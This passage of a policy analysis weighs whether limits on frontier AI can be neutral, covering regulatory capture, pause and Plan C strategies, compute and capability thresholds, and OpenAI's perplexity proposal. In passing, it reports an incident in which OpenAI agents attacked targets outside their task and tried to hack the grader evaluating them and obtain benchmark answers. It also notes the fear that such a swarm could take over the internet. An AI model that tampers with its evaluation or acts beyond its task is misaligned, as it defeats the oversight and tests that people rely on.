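Regulatory capture happens when regulated companies use their position to shape a rule in their favour. AI seems especially exposed, because the companies know more about their systems than any official does. Some of their proposals would also give them a formal role. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that would probably need industry funding to attract good staff and pay for large tests, Huamani reports. Elon Musk suggests that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two, since they have an incentive to keep one another honest. They would also have an incentive to prolong the reviews to delay their rivals' releases. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports deliberate pacing but objects to leaving control with "a handful of entities".

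Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one form of capture in American policymaking. They collected 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI from ten federal agencies, choosing only those the agency later responded to. They kept 2,664 of the 13,698 public comments, dropping very short ones, mass campaigns and files they couldn't read as text. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a check against hand-annotated comments, the model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form.

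Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies swamp regulators with technical material, as the theory of information capture predicts they will. In comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations supplied significantly more research and legal sources. Every group cited its own work, but a small number of organisations made over half of these self-citations.

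That is useful evidence against a crude version of the capture story, but it leaves out a lot. A company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and those results are what outsiders lack. The researchers also excluded reports attached to comments, and they did not study lobbying or private meetings. Most importantly, they did not measure what the agencies did with the material people sent them.

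Research on American regulation in general is mixed on that last question. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others that finds businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They repeat Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if no capture occurred. This evidence does not establish that capture would spoil a limit on computing, let alone that it must.

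Supporters of limits sometimes reply that the companies are asking for rules that would hurt them. Sam Altman of OpenAI concedes that safety measures have significant costs and says that pacing is worth them. But a rule that hurts its proposers is poor evidence of capture only if it hurts them relative to their rivals. A company might welcome a rule that cost it $1 billion if the same rule cost its closest rival $2 billion. The positions people took in September 2026 are mixed evidence of capture. The heads of the three dominant developers all supported pacing, which looks suspicious, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang opposed it. But Musk, whose company isn't one of the three, supported it too.

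### A switch with other uses

Even a fair limit needs institutions to enforce it, and a later government may use them for other purposes. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) similarly objects to a bill in Congress, which it describes as comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation. Governments do use such powers against companies that displease them. Cato Institute (2026) points out that American officials labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to change its product for the Pentagon.

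Buterin shares this fear, and told the *80,000 Hours* podcast that giving one organisation all the power could create a Big Brother nobody could escape. In response, he proposes that the soft pause use an all-or-nothing signature, which would authorise either all the covered hardware or none of it.

That protection lasts only as long as the hardware. Once every data centre contains a chip that needs permission to run, the same governments could require the next generation of chips to accept a separate signature for each country. The inspectors and the legal duty to install the part would already be in place. But the change would be hard to hide from chip designers, and the United States can already withhold chips from a country without a switch. The extra danger is therefore smaller than the total power of the system suggests. Nobody knows how much smaller, and someone who fears tyranny has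 to weigh it against the danger of an AI that nobody can stop, which is just as hard to estimate. Better drafting can't remove this objection, because it concerns the people who will hold power after the drafters have gone.

### Open models and Dorsey's middle position

Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Twitter and now runs the payments company Block, takes a position between Huang and the supporters of a pause. He favours independent testing and would accept narrowly justified restrictions. In July 2026 his company joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and more than 100 others in signing a letter that urges American policymakers to support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and not to restrict them prematurely. Block (2026) says that openness strengthens competition and lets organisations avoid depending on a single provider, and that it can improve security if someone pays for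 auditing and maintenance. Huddleston (2026), in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, adds that preventing the development of competitive open models in the United States would harm American industry.

The signatories have interests too. Block makes Goose, an AI agent that customers can use with various language models (Schwartz, 2025, *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose*), so it gains from a wide choice of cheap models. Nvidia gains when more people need chips to run these models.

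A limit can burden open models without mentioning them. Suppose a licence for any training run above a threshold requires the developer to be able to withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply easily, but one that publishes the weights cannot, because it has no control over the copies. Defenders of open models could fairly object that the condition excludes their whole way of doing business, and its author could fairly reply that a model nobody can withdraw is a real danger. The rule cannot prevent that danger without excluding open developers, because publishing the weights is both what creates the danger and how they compete.

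Testing before release avoids some of this, since an open model and a closed one can take the same test. It also has support from a company that sells closed models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing* that Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models in July 2026 but called for testing. Much depends on how independent and how public the tests are. Londoño complains in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that the White House's testing framework is voluntary, invite-only and unpublished. The government could fix the secrecy by publishing the framework. In the Washington Examiner, Londoño prefers voluntary guidelines and commitments to licences, but commitments that officials negotiate with the companies could easily be secret too.

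### Difficult or impossible

Buterin accepts that no mechanism is perfectly neutral, so critics do not contradict him by finding a company that gains from a proposed limit. To prove that no limit can be neutral in his sense, they would have to show that every workable limit favours identifiable people more than having no limit would.

The best evidence that no limit can be neutral is the small number of frontier developers, which no rewording of a limit can increase. But this shows that the people who write a limit know whom it will cover, and they may still not know who will gain. The same leading developer could lose from an approval process, gain from a ban on new training and lose from a general halt. A convincing proof would identify the winner before the limit took effect and show that the same party wins at every reasonable level of the limit. If the winner changes with the level,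 a neutral limit is still possible, provided that the people who set the level can't choose it to favor the party they want to win.

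## The case that effective limits need judgement and trusted hands

A limit can treat every developer alike and still fail to prevent a disaster. Some people who want AI development to slow down therefore put safety ahead of neutrality when the two conflict. They argue that nobody can list the dangerous capabilities in advance, so officials or evaluators need discretion to respond to what they find. They also argue that if the world never agrees on a common limit, which developer leads matters more than whether the rules treat all developers equally.

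### Dangers that nobody listed

A fixed public rule has to state what it restricts, and the people who write the list may leave out the item that turns out to matter. Alaga and Schuett point out in *Coordinated pausing* that new and sometimes dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably as developers scale up their models. In early December 2026, the US government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Commenting on this in his newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #197*) warned that AI will gain abilities in ways people were not considering, and that anyone who relies on a fixed list of what it will do is "reasoning from a bad premise".

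A company can also train a model to do well on a published test, and a capable model may attack the test itself. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. Evaluators with discretion could change their tests without notice. That would weaken the openness Buterin asks for, although they could publish each test after using it.

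The speed of AI progress is another difficulty. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Buterin's rule against frequent change relies on rule-makers not knowing who will gain, but at this pace they also can't foresee what their rules will regulate.

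OpenAI's blueprint for an American federal framework calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier systems and tell policymakers when changing risks warrant new safeguards. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the abilities to develop AI safely, to evaluate its risks, and to restrain development when necessary. A soft pause provides only restraint, so it still needs someone to evaluate the risk.

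This argument works well against rules that list particular dangers, but less well against rules in general. A cut in all computing would slow capabilities that nobody has thought of along with the familiar ones. Alaga and Schuett propose a fairly rule-like scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities and coordinate a pause when a model fails. The procedure could stay fixed while the tests changed. An official with discretion still won't test for a danger they have never imagined. The main advantage of discretion is that once somebody has noticed the danger, the official can act without waiting for a legislature.

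### Plan A, Plan C and burning the lead

Mowshowitz would like companies to stop building superintelligence, but he also says that some unexpected capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American firms with closed models did not have a large lead. Anthropic makes the same point about countries in an essay on AI leadership in 2028. In one scenario, American policymakers leave loopholes in the controls on China's access to computing power, Chinese companies catch up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and automate repression. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition, so readers have reason to be wary of its scenario. But an even-handed limit does give the lead to countries that ignore it.

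Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to companies in his October 2026 essay "Against SURA", where SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of SURA as three demands on people who are "alignment-pilled", meaning roughly that they take seriously the danger of AI whose goals conflict with ours. Companies run by such people should stop building frontier AI, employees should quit even if they work on safety, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not their rivals carry on.

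Alexander sorts the alternatives into Plan A, which covers every plan that works towards a global pause, including the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name, and Plan C, which covers what to do if no such pause happens. He strongly prefers Plan A. In his reply to Buterin, which Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he ranks a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. The pause supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, also wants China and the United States to slow down together. In that version, companies would stop training new models but keep running existing ones, so the pause would disrupt customers far less than Buterin's soft pause.

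Under Plan C, as Buterin describes it, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They then release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up. People call the pause "burning the lead" because the companies use up their head start on safety research.

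The length of the lead therefore limits how much safety the plan can provide. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique (CA23, 2026), estimates that Anthropic will end up with less than a month of lead to use.

A lead can also shrink as AI speeds up research. A rival that needs six months to catch up at today's pace would need only six weeks if its own models made it four times as productive. The leader's safety research might speed up too, but this helps Plan C only if AI helps with safety about as much as it helps with building more capable systems.

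### Why stopping alone might lose

Alexander believes that SURA sacrifices Plan C for a better chance at Plan A. If the careful companies stop and their best people leave, the race continues among developers who care less about safety. This argument depends on the probability of a global pause (p), the chance of avoiding catastrophe with one (a), and the chance of avoiding it under Plan C (c). The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is pa + (1 − p)c.

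Suppose a is 90%, and SURA raises p from 10% to 15%. If c is 50%, SURA helps only if it lowers c by less than about 2.4 percentage points. If c is 20%, SURA can lower it by up to 4.1 points and still help. If c is 2%, SURA helps even if it lowers c to zero. These numbers are invented, but they show why Alexander ties support for SURA to the belief that alignment under Plan C is "highly doomed". According to Mowshowitz, Alexander lists three other beliefs that could justify supporting SURA: that racing is wrong in itself, that it uses up valuable time, and that resignations help to raise awareness.

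Alexander also thinks SURA lowers p, in which case it fails whatever the value of c. Mowshowitz disagrees about both effects. He accepts that an extreme version could hurt Plan C, but expects reasonable versions to help it on balance, though he isn't sure. He also thinks the world can pursue both plans, with some people campaigning for a stop while others prepare in case that fails. He concedes that a global pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes would have to come through Plan C, which he considers Alexander's best point. The disagreement is mostly about how companies, politicians and the public would react, which theory can't settle.

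In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause, because a company can stop alone for a limited time and resume if nobody follows. Under Irving's proposal, the company would halt its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments, and move the staff to alignment and products. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and adapt the definition as others joined.

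A company with a one-month lead could try such a pause for about a month before losing its lead. It would have to judge whether its rivals had really stopped, and a rival could announce a pause while continuing to train in private. Irving sees a similar difficulty in promises to pause only under certain conditions, because companies tend not to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do. Setting an end date would help but wouldn't remove the problem. Irving's pause does well on neutrality, though, because a company that restricts only itself can't use the restriction against a competitor. Its private definition would become suspect only if it asked others to adopt it.

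### Can everyone follow Plan C?

Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He compares it to a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, which he finds openly domineering. He acknowledges that Alexander's tone is much wiser, but says both plans rest on the same argument, that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Any laboratory could make that argument about itself. Buterin attributes the attitude to a shift among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, by which he seems to mean relying on a few trusted people rather than seeking terms that most of the world would accept.

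He tests the plan against a principle he finds in Alexander's earlier writing and traces to the Golden Rule and Kant. The principle is that people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Plan C appears to fail this test, because if every laboratory that trusts itself races to be first, perhaps none will gain enough of a lead to burn. The laboratories also can't all be justified in their confidence, since if five are each 80% sure of being the most careful, at most one is right.

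Alexander answers with analogies. He would prefer a world without nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask a country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks war is evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or good people to desert its army. These examples suggest a conditional rule that a laboratory should accept a mutual pause if the others will, and otherwise avoid falling behind. If every laboratory followed that rule and could see the others following it, all of them would pause. The conditional rule therefore passes Buterin's test, although laboratories that doubted each other would race while following it.

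So the universalising argument doesn't defeat Plan C, because it considers only what would happen if everyone complied, while Alexander is asking what to do when some people won't. The argument does show that Plan C can't serve as a rule that all parties would accept, since nobody at a less trusted company or in Beijing has reason to agree that someone else's favourite laboratory should lead. Outsiders can judge laboratories by evidence as well as by the laboratories' own claims. CA23, for example, is critical of Anthropic but considers its models obviously better aligned in everyday use than OpenAI's. But a rival could dispute that judgement, and it might not hold for the next generation of models.

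Buterin's objection is stronger against the first stage of the plan. The companies are already racing, before any attempt at a worldwide agreement has conclusively failed. Each company's progress gives the others a reason to hurry, whereas Ukraine's decision to defend itself did not cause the invasion.

Pace finds Alexander's analogies misleading because the better side in them isn't building the thing that might kill everyone. He imagines a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, and then restore democracy. A government that had stopped the cartels, he suggests, shouldn't reward the militia. But his example includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Plan C is meant for a world where nobody can stop both sides. His last analogy avoids this problem. In it, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more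 upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety, and an employee must decide whether to stay. The answer seems to depend on how much the company would lower the chance of catastrophe, since a cut from 50% to 45% would be a poor reason to take part and a cut to 5% would be a serious one.

Even a successful Plan C would not settle who governs afterwards. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want AI systems to take charge, but have no better plan for what follows superintelligence. He considers every alternative to AI systems taking charge worse, except not building superintelligence.

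### Amodei's rules and Amodei's coalition

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that careful practices can succeed commercially, so that competitors copy them. He rejects the description of this strategy as a rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. CA23 instead interprets Anthropic's behaviour as a race to the most capable AI it can control, followed by a pause that uses up its lead.

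Two developments persuaded Amodei that building AI carefully was no longer enough. Since roughly the summer of 2026, AI's growing ability to build its successors has drastically sped up progress. After the Hugging Face incident, he also worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He uses "pacing" to mean that training continues, but slowly enough for companies to make each system safe and for outsiders to confirm it.

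His September essay sets out three steps, and the November sequel proposes five elements for legislation. Some of these are general rules, and others depend on a group of companies and governments. The classification below is this report's own.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Where it relies on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators embedded in companies | Every frontier company, if governments require it | Evaluators' judgement |
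| Risk assessments, testing and auditing | Companies under the legislation | Assessors' and auditors' judgement |
| Speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower frontier | Companies under the legislation | Whoever sets the pace |
| Common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Frontier companies in democracies | The coalition and its governments |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Any government that agrees | Verification, with American export controls still in place |

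The domestic measures could be fairly neutral, depending on the details. Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The international part openly favours the United States. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The plan is meant to preserve a particular country's position, which is a serious fault by Buterin's first rule. That aim may also make the plan acceptable in Washington, but a Chinese official would have little reason to see it as fair.

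Critics disagree about who should hold the authority instead. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and OpenAI agrees that no single laboratory, company or interest group should decide the pace. Amodei also wants governments involved, so the sharper dispute is over which governments. He had earlier called for a coalition of democracies. In response, the Toda Peace Institute proposed a United Nations process on verification that would give the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks a central role in setting standards. The proposal would give the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition.

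### If the neutral limit comes too late

The institute wants that process to begin before the next major leap in capability. If Amodei is right about the next six to twelve months, the process may not finish in time. The soft pause could come even later, because at the growth rates assumed earlier, the trusted chips would take about four years to reach 90% of industrial computing power.

Suppose a coalition can impose a partial limit today that removes 40% of the danger, while a neutral worldwide limit would remove 80% but take years to arrive. If the danger is the same every year for ten years, the neutral limit is the better choice if it arrives in less than five years. If all the danger falls in the next three years, the neutral limit has to arrive in less than eighteen months. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to accept an unfair limit than people who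 expect slower progress.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping too much. She expects that badly designed rules will very often just slow development more than intended. She also thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. Her argument is persuasive about limits that are too strict, but it doesn't address limits that are strict for some developers and lenient for others. Such limits can leave the favoured developer with lasting power.

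A coalition might start with a limit that favours some countries and replace it with a neutral one later. It would then not have to choose between the two, unless the first limit made excluded countries less willing to join or favoured countries less willing to give up their advantage. The two camps disagree about whether a non-neutral limit that works now is better than a neutral one that may come too late, and whether accepting the first would prevent the second.

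## Whether a threshold can favour no one and still track danger

Lawmakers in Europe and several American states have already enacted thresholds, so there is a record to examine. A threshold seems to fit Buterin's rules better than any other limit because it is a single public number that names nobody. But it is only worth having if it keeps separating dangerous models from harmless ones as the technology changes.

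### The numbers now in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
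|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
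| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | The legislature |

New York first identified large developers by how much they had spent on computing. A 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue test, and the law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws still differ in details such as reporting deadlines. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

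The European threshold allows exceptions in both directions. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that it considers just as dangerous. California's law leaves officials less discretion, but a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis reports that the legislature narrowed the bill to answer its opponents, partly by dropping a requirement for independent audits and partly by raising the law's second threshold, the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

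Whether a law covers a model can depend heavily on the threshold chosen. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 4 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹³ training tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. European law presumes that this model is a systemic risk, while California and New York don't count it as a frontier model. If the developer then used another 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning (a later stage of training, which rewards the model for good answers), California would count that too, and the total would just exceed its threshold. If the model activated only a tenth of its parameters for each token, as many recent designs do, the compute before reinforcement learning would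 fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the thresholds in all three places.

These laws mostly require developers to test and disclose, so a badly placed threshold does limited harm. Neutrality matters more when a threshold decides who may build an AI system. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), similarly presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies, and treats which companies the law should cover as something California still has to work out.

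### Three limits without names

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This ratio compares two sites, not two countries. Using that ratio, suppose party A has 100 units of computing power and party B has 7. A treaty could limit both parties in at least three ways without naming either.

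| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | A's advantage | Who could run a project needing 5 units | Who could run one needing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 7 | 14 to 1 | Both | A |
| Cap of 10 units | 10 | 7, rising to 10 | 1.4 to 1, then none | Both | Neither |
| 90% cut for all | 10 | 0.7 | 14 to 1 | A | Neither |
| Freeze | 100 | 7 | 14 to 1 | Both | A |

The cap is best for B, which gives up nothing and can catch up with A. The cut leaves A with the same 10 units but preserves its lead, and it is the only rule that prevents B from running the smaller project while still allowing A to run it. Neither party loses anything on the first day of a freeze. Who gains from it later depends on how fast each would have grown. If B would have tripled its computing power every year while A doubled, B would have overtaken A in the seventh year, and the freeze prevents that. If export controls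 would have made B grow more slowly than A, the freeze keeps B's 7% from shrinking.

So a rule can meet Buterin's first condition as written and still determine who wins, and a negotiator can work out who will benefit by dividing two numbers.

A and B could compromise between the cap and the cut. One formula would allow each party 10 × sᵃ units, where s is the party's computing power as a fraction of A's. With a = 1, this is the 90% cut, and B keeps 0.7. With a = 0, it is the cap, and B may have 10. With a = ½, B keeps about 2.6, and A's advantage falls to just under 4 to 1. The formula is simple and public, but the parties would still fight, now over the value of a.

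Any value of a below 1 also rewards splitting. If the rule applied to companies and A split into two firms of 50 units each, the halves could keep 14 units between them under the compromise and 20 under the cap, compared with 10 if A stayed whole. The proportional cut is the only version companies can't get around by reorganising, but it also does the most to preserve the leader's position. A drafter who wanted a cap would need rules about common ownership, which would bring back some of the complexity a single number was supposed to avoid.

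### How a fixed number decays

A computing threshold that was fair and effective when legislators chose it will not stay effective, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data and so need less computing power to reach a given capability. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years a limit of T permits a model that would originally have needed T × gᵗ. At g = 3, that is 9T after two years and 81T after four.

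Nobody knows g precisely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing power needed for a given performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over four years, a fixed limit would loosen by a factor of 64 on the central estimate, 11 at the low end and almost 800 at the high end.

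That estimate uses data from before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did in the two years before. Larger training runs account for some of that growth, so the index doesn't measure g directly, but the acceleration is a reason to suspect that g is now above 2.8.

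There may not be a single g. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a new design saves about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If that pattern is common, a threshold near the frontier decays faster than a low one, and developers with the most hardware gain the most from each discovery, even a public one.

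One response is to lower the threshold as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to stop the same models. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of that size costs about $5 million, or under $2 million if the price of computing halves every two years. The law would then cover start-ups, as critics of compliance costs fear. Raising the threshold would spare those firms but let through more capable models each year. A threshold therefore cannot keep tracking both a fixed capability and a fixed group of large companies, and the drafter has to choose between them.

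Whichever it is, somebody has to update the number or accept the drift. The scoring of the options below is original.

| Method | Simplicity | Slow change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | One number | Changes only when legislators amend the law | Loosens every year |
| Indexed formula | A starting number and a yearly rate | The formula stays fixed while its result moves | Errors in the rate compound |
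| Regulator's revision | One number, plus a procedure for revising it | Changes when officials think it should | Officials know who is near the line |

A formula fits Buterin's rule against frequent change fairly well, because legislators settle every future value on the day they write it and could print the schedule in the law. But they may get the rate wrong. If they assume that g is 3 and it turns out to be 5, the limit will be almost five times too loose after three years. They could instead tell an agency to measure g every year, but much of the data belongs to the companies under the limit, which would gain from a low estimate.

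A regulator can correct such mistakes, but doing so invites every affected company to argue about the correction. Waiting eighteen months between announcing a revision and putting it into effect would make it harder for officials to predict who would be just above the line by then, which would restore some of Buterin's veil of ignorance. But at g = 3 the old limit would loosen about fivefold during the wait. A published schedule that lapses after four or five years, when legislators would have to look at the evidence again, seems a better compromise than a permanent number or yearly revision.

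### What training compute no longer predicts

All of this assumes that training compute is a reasonable guide to danger at any one time. Part of the case for this assumption is solid. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a regular curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. A developer who keeps the same training recipe can therefore expect a model trained with more computing power to predict text better.

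Comparisons between developers, or between years, are much less reliable. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used no more than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used considerably less. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that an Anthropic researcher confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there notes that the company's largest models may still exceed the threshold.

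This counts against California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with one model above the threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to publish a report on a new model below it, however capable that model is. About a year after the law passed, some of the best models in the world are apparently exempt for this reason.

backslashN draws a wider conclusion about agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. That plan would let researchers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for 100 days. After two years at g = 3, about 3,200 chips could produce the same capability in the same time. Inspectors would have to watch many more buildings.

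A training threshold misses some of the computing that developers now use to get results. A reasoning model improves its answers by generating more text before it replies, and this happens after training. The model in the worked case uses about 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A user who lets it write a million tokens on a hard problem instead of a thousand uses a thousand times as much computing power, but the model's legal status stays the same. A threshold on the computing used to run models could cover this, but it would also cover harmless services that run at enormous scale because they are popular.

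In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large one's ability, even though its own training run may fall far below the threshold. To address this, the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. European guidelines count the computing a developer uses to generate its own training data. These additions make the threshold track danger better, but each requires another definition that drafters may dispute.

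Low-communication training creates a different sort of gap, because it lets separate sites train one model while exchanging results only occasionally. A law that counts a model's total operations still covers such a run, but a rule based on the size of a data centre would not, since each of the ten sites in the worked case would do only 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both kinds of rule become harder to enforce, because ten ordinary buildings are harder to find than one enormous one.

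Computing power still has some use as a filter, because nearly all the largest training runs still belong to companies that deserve scrutiny. But a strict prohibition can't rely on a FLOP threshold for long, and people who want such a prohibition have started to look for a measure more closely tied to the danger.

### Thresholds on capability

A capability threshold applies when a model can do a particular thing, such as help a novice to make a biological weapon. It wouldn't become outdated as algorithms improve, and it would apply however the developer had reached the result. Companies already set such thresholds for themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. All the policies it studied for its first review relied on capability thresholds,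 which covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that can copy themselves and keep themselves running, and models that can automate AI research.

In most cases the company writes the threshold and the test, runs the test, and decides what the result means. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of the five leading developers it named sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A limit like this fails the second of the five questions because an outsider who distrusts the company can't confirm much.

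California may move some of this work to the state. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The governor also recently signed a separate law that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Moving the test out of the company makes it more neutral, but gives interested parties more reason to try to influence the choice of auditors and the wording of the standards.

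Two proposed ballot measures in California show how quickly a rule can accumulate adjustable parts. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists six measures of a company's size, including its valuation, the capital it has raised, its number of AI staff and a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which a commission could adjust. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a measure under which seven appointed commissioners would define the capability threshold. A commission can respond to dangers that nobody listed, but it could also change the definition slightly to include one company and leave out its closest rival.

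Measurement error adds to the difficulty. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law drew its line at 155, the model would fall below it, but the evidence would barely favour that result over the opposite one. A developer could also retake a test until it got a result it liked. If a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, and the developer may submit the most favourable of three independent results, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of appearing safe. A neutral test needs a rule, fixed beforehand, about how many attempts count and who chooses the settings.

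The model may also interfere. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's model was trying to get the answers to the benchmark, according to a California Assembly hearing paper.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested a measure that falls between computing power and tested capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that, although modern AI uses many methods, most of the intelligence comes from one simple process: training a program to compress, or equivalently to predict, a very large body of text. Pachocki proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

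To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely options.

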